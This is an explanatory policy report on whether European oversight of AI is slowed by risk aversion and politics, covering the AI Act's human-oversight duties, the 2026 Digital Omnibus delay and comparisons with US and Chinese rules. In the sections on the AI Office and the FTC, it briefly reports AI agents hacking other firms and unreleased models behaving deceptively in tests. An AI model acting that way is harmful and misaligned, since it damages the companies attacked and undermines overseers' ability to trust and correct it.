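# Human oversight of AI in Europe: whether risk aversion and slow politics hold it back, and what would bring faster change

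## What the claim says, and who oversees AI in Europe

The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, a 2024 law that bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others and places duties on the companies that build the most versatile models. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere. Even so, a common complaint is that Europe oversees AI poorly because Europeans avoid risk and their politics moves slowly, and that only a shock such as a serious accident will bring faster change. Most of the argument concerns the EU and its 27 member states. Britain, which left the EU in 2020 and makes its own rules, offers a nearby comparison.

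The complaint combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Europe might oversee AI poorly for reasons unrelated to caution. It might be slow and still do better than other governments. A shock might speed up oversight even where patient work would have achieved the same result. Whether Europe oversees AI poorly also depends on the standard used. Its oversight can look strict compared with that of other governments, but incomplete compared with what its own laws set out, because many of the duties in them do not yet apply. Perhaps every government falls short when judged against what the newest AI systems can do.

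### Two kinds of oversight, and one hiring tool

"Oversight" covers two things. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, watch, correct or stop an AI system in use. Public supervision is the work of authorities that check the companies building or using AI. Both apply when, for example, an employer buys software that reads CVs, scores each one against the job description and passes the best five to a recruiter.

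The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The ninth ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. The next level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet a list of requirements. Examples include exam scoring, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts CVs. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules, and the Act does not regulate the rest. General-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, have a separate chapter, with requirements that depend on their capabilities.

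Whether the Act treats hiring software as high-risk depends on how much the software influences who gets the job. In a set of worked examples, the European Commission counts a ranking tool as high-risk even where recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a main input to their decision. It does not count software that only files the contents of CVs in a searchable database, or an assistant that helps applicants improve their own CVs.

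For high-risk systems, *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, obliges the maker to design the product so that the person overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- halt the system safely, for instance with a stop button.

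Under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, the employer also has duties. It must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must tell applicants that the system is in use. If the employer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use and alert the authorities.

These requirements ensure that people can oversee the system, but nothing in Article 14 obliges the recruiter to open the CVs that the software ranked sixth and below. The article requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and it allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

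The EU's data protection law protects the same recruiter's applicants. Article 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If an employer relies on contract or consent, the applicant can still demand that a human step in, and can contest the result.

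Much then depends on the word "solely", because an employer could argue that a recruiter who clicks "approve" on every shortlist has made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected much of that argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when banks give it a determining role in granting loans. The same reasoning seems to apply to a CV score that recruiters routinely follow. British law draws a similar line. Under the *Introduction* to automated decisions in recruitment from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

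Article 22 already protects applicants, but Article 14 will not bind makers of hiring tools until December 2027, after a postponement in 2026. A tool already on the market by then can stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Article 22 may also change. The Commission proposed a wider reform of the GDPR in November 2025, and EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft by national governments had dropped a plan to weaken the article. The reform is not yet law. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament still had to settle its own, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

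A national authority would normally supervise the maker of the CV tool. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, the AI Office in Brussels generally supervises the maker instead. Makers of nearly identical tools can therefore have different supervisors. The employer using the tool stays under national supervision in both cases.

### Who does what in the EU

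The Commission proposes laws, and Parliament and the Council amend and adopt them together. Citizens elect Parliament directly, while the Council consists of ministers from the member states. In 2026 they used this procedure to amend the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament backed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

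*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* describes enforcement as a "two-level governance architecture". Each member state names authorities to supervise most AI systems, and had to do so by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025). The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models across the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Each national government also sends one representative to a European AI Board, which has no enforcement powers. The Board advises and coordinates, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

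Article 14 requires AI systems that people can "effectively" oversee, and software firms need to know what that means in a product they can test. Two less visible organisations, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, write the technical specifications for this. Authorities presume that a firm complies with the law if it follows the officially published ones. The two bodies had missed two deadlines by August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Part of the timetable of European AI law therefore depends on unelected technical committees that ministers don't control.

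### Whose caution, and which delay

"Risk-averse" can describe regulators, investors or the public. A cautious regulator restricts a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm. The usual justification is the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty about a serious danger is no reason to delay protection. A cautious investor buys safe assets rather than shares in AI start-ups. A worried citizen may want strict rules, or may feel a vague unease that never affects how they vote. These attitudes need not go together, so a pension fund manager's reluctance to invest in a start-up is very little evidence of whether a civil servant would be willing to fine OpenAI.

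"Slow" is just as vague, because it can refer to three different delays. The first runs from an event, such as a scandal or a technical breakthrough, to the adoption of a law. The second runs from adoption to the day the law applies. Lawmakers create some of this delay on purpose, to give companies time to adapt and standards bodies time to write standards. The third runs from a company's breach to action by an authority, and it depends most on the supervisor's staff and willingness to act. The law also allows some of this third delay. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

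Anyone who measures Europe's response lag, the time from an event to an official step, therefore has to name the step. A parliament can pass a law within months of a scandal but have it apply only years later, so the response can count as fast or slow depending on which date is used.

### How caution could weaken oversight

Caution would seem to produce more oversight. Officials who take the precautionary principle seriously have a reason to regulate early and inspect often, and the EU passed its comprehensive AI law before anyone else. Anyone who claims that risk aversion holds oversight back therefore has to explain how caution leads to weak supervision.

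Its best-known advocates do not supply one. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, makes a serious case in *Europe's Innovation Lethargy Should Be a Lesson of What Not to Do* that Europe suffers from risk aversion. But it blames the precautionary principle and timid investors for weak innovation, not for weak oversight. It argues that EU laws "prioritize control and oversight at the expense of flexibility", which is nearly the reverse of the popular complaint about oversight. One can accept everything ITIF writes about European caution and conclude that Europe oversees AI too much.

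EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, rejects the diagnosis. Its *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) argues that the 2026 amendments weakened the AI Act before key safeguards fully applied. It blames "a deregulation agenda sold as simplification", with weak evidence and a rushed process. On this account, the problem was politics that moved too fast, not caution. Both organisations are campaigning groups, and neither text tests its explanation against a rival.

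Risk aversion could hold back oversight through investment. If cautious investors leave European AI companies short of money, the leading developers grow up elsewhere, and European officials end up supervising firms whose engineers, computers and head offices are abroad. ITIF gives the example of DeepMind, a London laboratory that struggled to raise money from European venture capitalists before Google bought it in 2014. The EU still has leverage over foreign companies, because the AI Act binds those that sell in the EU and officials can threaten to close a large market to them. That threat may have less effect on what happens inside a foreign laboratory. When the AI Office began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026, after their AI agents had hacked other firms, lawyers disputed how far the Act reached, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

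Fear of falling behind could have a similar effect. A government that worries about losing the AI race to the United States and China may postpone rules that it would otherwise want. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the American vice-president J.D. Vance warned Europe against "overly precautionary" regulation. European politicians were by then promising "massive investments" and "light regulation", according to press coverage gathered in The Week's *Paris AI Summit*. This is also risk aversion, but the feared loss is economic. It would reconcile much of EDRi's account with the popular claim, since governments may deregulate because they are afraid. The timing of the postponement fits this explanation but doesn't prove that fear caused it, and the official reasons were different.

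Or the caution may come from the officials who enforce the law. They might prefer to wait because their powers are new, the companies can afford excellent lawyers, and a defeat in court would bind later cases. The early record is mixed. The AI Office sent its first requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers, on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That is quick for a new regulator, but a request commits officials to far less than a fine does. By November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, presumably because they were not sure of getting it.

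The main rival to risk aversion as an explanation is that Europe may simply lack the capacity. The European Parliament and Council gave reasons of this kind in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) for postponing the high-risk rules. They said that the standards and the national authorities were late, and that starting on time would have raised costs and put effective application at risk. The same law calls on the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. These reasons are not conclusive, because lawmakers have an interest in citing practical obstacles rather than their own caution, but the missed deadlines for the standards are on record.

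The explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is capacity, money and recruitment should help even without an accident, and an accident would draw attention to the AI Office without giving it more trained inspectors. If the problem is that governments fear economic decline, extra inspectors would be waiting for rules that ministers keep postponing. An accident might then matter a good deal, because it could make AI seem more dangerous than falling behind. The causes can also reinforce each other. An office short of engineers has good reason to avoid conflict, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is timid or overstretched.

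## How long each stage of Europe's AI rules has taken

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the last rules for high-risk systems will start to apply on 2 August 2028, 87 months (a little over seven years) later. The EU publishes the date of almost every step, so anyone can see which steps took longest, although the popular complaint treats the whole period as one long delay.

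*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) gives most of the dates of the negotiation. The Council's position dates from 6 December 2022, according to *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The European Parliamentary Research Service lists when the rules start to apply.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Council agrees its position | 6 December 2022 | 20 |
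| Parliament agrees its position | 14 June 2023 | 26 |
| Council and Parliament reach a deal | 8 December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 79 (originally 63) |
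| Duties for high-risk systems in products apply | 2 August 2028 | 87 (originally 75) |

Making the law took 39 of the 87 months. The other 48 are the wait between the Act's entry into force and the start of its last duties. The slowest part of the lawmaking was reaching agreement within each institution. Member states needed more than 19 months to agree a common position and Parliament needed almost 26, while negotiations between them took less than six and ended with a 36-hour session. Legal checks, final votes and publication took nearly eight more. These figures exclude the drafting inside the Commission before April 2021.

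Lawmakers planned most of the waiting. The original Act gave makers of stand-alone systems, such as the CV-ranking tool, two years to prepare, and makers of products containing AI, such as medical devices, three years. The 2026 amendments extended these periods by 16 and 12 months respectively. Even without the amendments, the wait for products would have lasted almost as long as the lawmaking.

### What ChatGPT changed in the bill

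OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the bill was 19 months old. The Commission had written the bill around particular uses of AI, so a model with thousands of uses had no obvious place in it.

The usual account, also given in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), is that ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard and forced significant changes. Uuk (2026) disputes part of this in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Uuk has an interest in the matter because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which had warned about the gap in August 2021, but other records support the chronology.

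Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, added an article on general-purpose AI. It had little effect because, as Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) explains, such AI stayed outside the law unless someone sold or used it for a specific purpose that the law covered. France took the chair in 2022 and proposed stronger duties. Member states discussed a French text on 17 May 2022, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe, six months before ChatGPT launched. The Council's position, with its own section on general-purpose AI, came six days after the launch. Twenty-seven governments couldn't have drafted and agreed that section in six days, so ChatGPT can't have prompted it.

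ChatGPT made the subject politically urgent. According to Gstrein and colleagues, Parliament's position of June 2023 was the first draft to take systems like it fully into account. The draft set separate duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other products run. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that challenged Parliament's position that autumn, and general-purpose AI became one of the most disputed subjects in the talks. Under the final deal, all makers of general-purpose models have basic duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks.

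The European Parliament adopted a text with new duties six and a half months after ChatGPT's release, and the EU institutions agreed on the final version after just over a year. The duties applied after 32 months, and the Commission could enforce them after 44. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027, 56 months after the release, to comply.

The slow pace may even have helped. If the institutions had finished the bill in early 2022, they would have had to reopen a new law or leave a gap in it when ChatGPT came out. Because the bill was still open, they could add a chapter to it. That was partly luck, and a surprise that comes just after a law has passed would be harder to deal with.

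### Why the standards are late

The technical standards have fallen furthest behind schedule. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. The first one gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was about 41 months after the request, slightly longer than the EU took to pass the Act.

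One likely cause of the delay is that the Commission asked for the standards about seven months before negotiators settled the text that the standards had to fit. Another is that the procedure relies on consensus among industry, small firms, academics and civil society groups. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed it up in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final formal vote if the public consultation went well. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Several committee members warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

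The first standard covers quality management, meaning how a company controls and documents the development of its high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026. It had no special legal force yet, because the Commission first checks each standard against the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The remaining high-risk standards were still in development in October 2026. By then, the maker of a CV-ranking tool could follow an official standard for its paperwork and internal controls, but not for the design of human oversight.

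Guidance for general-purpose models came faster. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It relies instead on a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign and use to show that they comply. Uuk writes that nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in the drafting. The code appeared on 10 July 2025, two months after the deadline in the Act but only 11 months after the Act entered into force. Unlike following an official standard, following the code does not create a presumption of compliance. Still, the institutions that produced it in under a year waited more than three years for an official standard for other AI systems. Much of that delay seems to come from the procedure they chose rather than from a general European dislike of haste.

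### A postponement passed in eight months

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament followed on 26 March. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. They had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed about AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal.

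The original Act took almost five times as long, but this comparison overstates how much faster the EU has become. The Omnibus mostly changed dates and details in an existing body of law, while the Act had to create it. The Omnibus negotiators also had a hard deadline, because without a new law by 2 August 2026, the high-risk duties would have started for companies that had no standards to follow. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026) describes adoption before that date as a priority.

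The Commission had saved time on preparation too. Its last call for evidence closed on 14 October 2025, five weeks before the proposal. It carried out no separate impact assessment, because it considered the changes "technical in nature". The European Parliamentary Research Service noted in March 2026 that some stakeholders did not accept this argument. Parliament had asked in September 2025 for impact assessments of all legislative proposals.

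Even with these reservations, eight months is fast enough to refute the strong version of the claim, that European institutions can't legislate quickly. No accident forced the postponement. The scandal over sexual images from the chatbot Grok led lawmakers to add a ban to the bill, but the Commission had already proposed the new dates.

The institutions moved fast because they broadly agreed. In March, 569 members of Parliament supported its position, 45 opposed it and 23 abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. But support fell from 89% in that vote to 65% in the final vote in June, mostly because many more members abstained.

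### What moved and what stayed

The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems together, including human oversight under Article 14 and employers' duties under Article 26. The exemption for systems already on the market is also generous, because a single copy lawfully sold before the relevant date exempts later copies of the same design.

Many other rules kept their original dates. The first bans have applied since February 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Makers of generative systems already on the market got four extra months to add machine-readable marks to their output.

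The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, which can now carry out inspections, make companies' commitments binding and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues. The Omnibus therefore did not pause regulation of general-purpose models, although it came close to doing so for the recruiter's software.

### Testing the reasons for the delay

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, cites delays as the official reason for allowing more time. Those delays are real, but the institutions were partly responsible for them. The Commission was supposed to provide guidance for companies, and the member states were supposed to set up national authorities.

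The unfinished standards are also a better argument for the Commission's original plan than for the final law. The Commission wanted the duties for stand-alone systems to start six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and the duties for products to start 12 months after. December 2027 and August 2028 were the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed, which gave companies certainty but took away the public's chance of an earlier start. That chance was probably small, because only one standard was in force by October 2026.

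Officials openly cite competitiveness as a motive. When the Council adopted the Omnibus, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union", according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The same statement traces the policy to autumn 2024, when EU leaders responded to Mario Draghi's report on the European economy by calling for a "simplification revolution". Leaders had thus decided to lighten EU rules before the standards missed their first deadline in April 2025. The missed deadlines then gave them a good argument for postponing these rules in particular.

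The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. That is very little for an economy the size of the EU's, so the later dates may have mattered more as a signal to business than for the savings.

Industry pressure for a delay is well documented, and the law firm Morgan Lewis lists it first among the causes in *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 and got both. But the Commission had already proposed the same dates as outer limits, so the match doesn't by itself show how much influence industry had.

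Other requests failed, at least partly. Telecommunications companies wanted the high-risk rules to apply no sooner than a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe wanted a year's grace for marking AI-generated content, but lawmakers allowed four months. Several business organisations wanted product-safety laws to govern AI in the products they already cover. Lawmakers did this for machinery, but for other products they allowed only limited exceptions where the AI rules and product-safety laws overlap. Companies got a good deal of what they wanted, though this doesn't show how much they would have got without lobbying.

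Pressure from Washington is the hardest explanation to test. Neither the European Commission's proposal nor the recitals of the final law list it as a reason, but this proves little because governments rarely mention foreign pressure in their legislation. The timing is consistent with it, since the American vice-president criticised European regulation in Paris nine months before the proposal.

The content of the changes fits less well with the idea that ministers mainly wanted to satisfy Washington. If they had, they would probably have started by relaxing the duties for general-purpose models, which fall most directly on OpenAI, Google and other American developers. Instead, the EU kept the dates of those duties and gave their supervisor more power. However, American companies also sell high-risk systems, so they benefited from the delay too.

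### Critics on both sides

Consumer and rights groups said the Commission's Omnibus proposal would weaken protection. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay and to looser rules on staff training and registration. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, called the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Lawmakers later reversed parts of the proposal. A company that sells a tool for a sensitive purpose but decides it is not high-risk must still register it, though with less information. Companies must also still support their staff in learning about AI.

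The delay itself remained in place. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the EU's data protection bodies accepted that some change of timing might be justified, but warned against long periods in which companies sell high-risk systems without the core safeguards. That warning is hard to answer, because the Act's requirements for human oversight will come too late for an applicant whom a ranking tool rejects in autumn 2027.

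In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and on this view they only gave the EU more time.

Both complaints can be right, because lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements but left most of them unchanged. That disappoints both people who want the requirements now and people who want lighter ones. Under Raposo's argument, companies will have the same case for another postponement if the remaining standards are not ready by late 2027.

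The dates show how fast the institutions moved, but they are poor evidence of motive. A 16-month delay could mean that ministers feared economic decline, gave in to lobbyists or had no standards to offer. European dates alone also cannot show whether 39 months is slow for a law of this size, because that depends on what other governments achieved in the same period.

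## What the United States and China require, and how quickly they acted

Neither the United States nor China has a general AI law like the AI Act. The American federal government has relied on presidential orders and on consumer law written before computers existed, while several states have passed their own laws. Chinese ministries have issued a series of narrow rules.

China had binding rules for systems like ChatGPT in force eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI 11 months after the release. Europe was the slowest, with its duties for general-purpose models applying after 32 months, in August 2025. By then the American order was no longer in force, because Donald Trump had revoked it six months earlier.

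The table compares the AI Act with the main American and Chinese measures.

| | EU: AI Act | US federal: Executive Order 14409 | California: SB 53 | China: generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must accept supervision | Makers of general-purpose models; makers and users of high-risk systems | Nobody; developers of frontier models may volunteer | Developers of the largest models | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
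| Checks before or after release | Companies test first; officials check mainly afterwards | Government access before release | Companies publish their own assessments at release and report incidents afterwards | Security assessment and registration before; content controls after |
| Binding? | Yes, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who can stop a model | The Commission; national authorities for most high-risk systems | Nobody under the order | Nobody under the act | The internet regulator |
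| Time from draft or proposal to application | 51 months for general-purpose models; 79 to 87 for high-risk systems | In force on signature; details due in 60 days | 12 months | 4 months |

The measures also differ in which models they cover. California counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough measure of scale. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so its strictest duties apply to models trained with a tenth as much computing.

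### Orders that a president can sign and revoke

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes Biden's approach as voluntary, and most of it was. But the order also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make developers report on the training and safety tests of very large models. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of this reporting requirement in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office.

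Trump's own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, came after a hands-off period. Cameron writes that Trump had only recently backed away from an earlier draft, which was partly a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic, its developer, considered too dangerous to release publicly. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires federal agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may choose those partners together with officials.

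The 30 days are a maximum, and a developer can offer fewer or none. Industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow down releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The order gives officials no power to delay a release, even if they find something alarming during the review. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

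The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, identifies three possible gaps in this design: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. It also sees a shift from the safety concerns of Biden's order, such as whether a model acts on human values, towards security against cyberattacks. Outsiders can't easily check how the scheme works. By September the White House had shared an outline with a handful of companies but had not published the details, as LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

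Still, "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Competitors that saw this happen have good reason to agree to voluntary measures. American officials can therefore act forcefully, but companies and the public have little way of knowing in advance when they will.

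### State laws, and attempts to override them

The main American law on frontier models already in force is California's SB 53. The state's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down (a "kill switch"), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, a narrower bill, entered the legislature in January 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, 12 months later and almost 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

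Under SB 53, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which can cause harm before any customer sees them.

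California can fine a company for breaking these rules but can't keep its model off the market. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026), which also covers American law. The AI Act caps fines for makers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Newsom signed two more acts in September 2026, on independent assessment and auditing, again without a kill switch.

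New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its sponsors introduced it in March 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating a softer version. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after it was introduced. That is much faster than the AI Act, but the RAISE Act covers far less.

American rules for hiring software are also older than the European ones. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that lets employers use tools like the CV-ranking software only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool favours candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law addresses a narrower problem than the AI Act, because an employer can comply without giving anyone the competence or authority to overrule the ranking.

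Like Europe, Colorado has postponed AI rules. It passed a broad law on high-risk AI, including hiring tools, in May 2024. In August 2025, before any of it applied, lawmakers delayed its start by five months.

The US federal government has put much of its effort into trying to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to block enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* calls it uncertain whether this one would survive a constitutional challenge.

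Members of Congress from both parties then tried a compromise. A June 2026 House draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

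The lack of a federal AI law four years after ChatGPT could mean that Congress is slow or that it doesn't want one. According to the University of Turku essay, analysts see the absence of a law as a deliberate choice to leave industry alone, and technology lobbying has long slowed federal action.

### An investigation without an AI law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, acted without waiting for Congress. It opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, and a spokesperson confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC sent the subpoenas on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from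 AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The subpoenas followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

The FTC is using a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices that dates from 1938. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, for example if a company advertises safeguards it doesn't have. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. These tests are easier to apply to a broken promise than to a dangerous model. If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, for example, the FTC first has to explain how this harmed or misled consumers.

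The FTC's remedies also tend to follow a violation rather than prevent it. For a first breach of the general ban, the FTC usually can't impose a fine. It typically obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. These orders can be demanding. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

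The AI Office sent its first requests for information about seven weeks before the FTC issued its subpoenas. Europe needed five years of lawmaking and waiting to get that small lead over an agency with no AI law, which counts against the Act if the only goal is to start an investigation. The Act should matter more later, because the AI Office can check whether companies meet written duties to test models and report serious incidents, while the FTC has to stretch a rule about honest business.

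The American investigation also depends heavily on the administration of the day. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs a presidential task force on AI. The agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched its shares to investors. It also demanded testimony from individuals at other AI companies, but it named only Anthropic. To Curi, this appeared to confirm the company's warning that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it isn't independent of politics either, but the AI Act fixes the duties it enforces.

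### How Chinese ministries write rules quickly

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has led the work on four main sets of AI rules. Each took less than a year from public draft to force:

- Rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in feeds and online shops, took six months, from August 2021 to 1 March 2022.
- Rules on synthetic media, such as deepfakes, took just over 11 months, from January 2022 to 10 January 2023.
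- The measures on generative AI took four months, from April 2023 to 15 August 2023.
- The duty to label AI-generated content took eleven and a half months, from September 2024 to 1 September 2025.

The labelling duty allows the closest comparison with Europe. Chinese companies must attach both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. The AI Act contains similar duties, which started to apply in August 2026, 63 months after the Commission's proposal. They had to wait while the European institutions argued about the rest of the bill, including face recognition and general-purpose models.

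China's ministries can move fast because these rules do not need a vote in the legislature. Laws on cybersecurity and personal data already gave the ministries most of the powers they needed, so they only had to apply them to a new product. The CAC gave the public about a month to comment on the draft generative AI measures. No elected opposition could delay the measures, and Chinese courts rarely restrain a central ministry.

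Companies and economic officials still seem to have had some influence. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could do. The final version requires them to take effective steps to improve the data's quality. It also exempts companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public.

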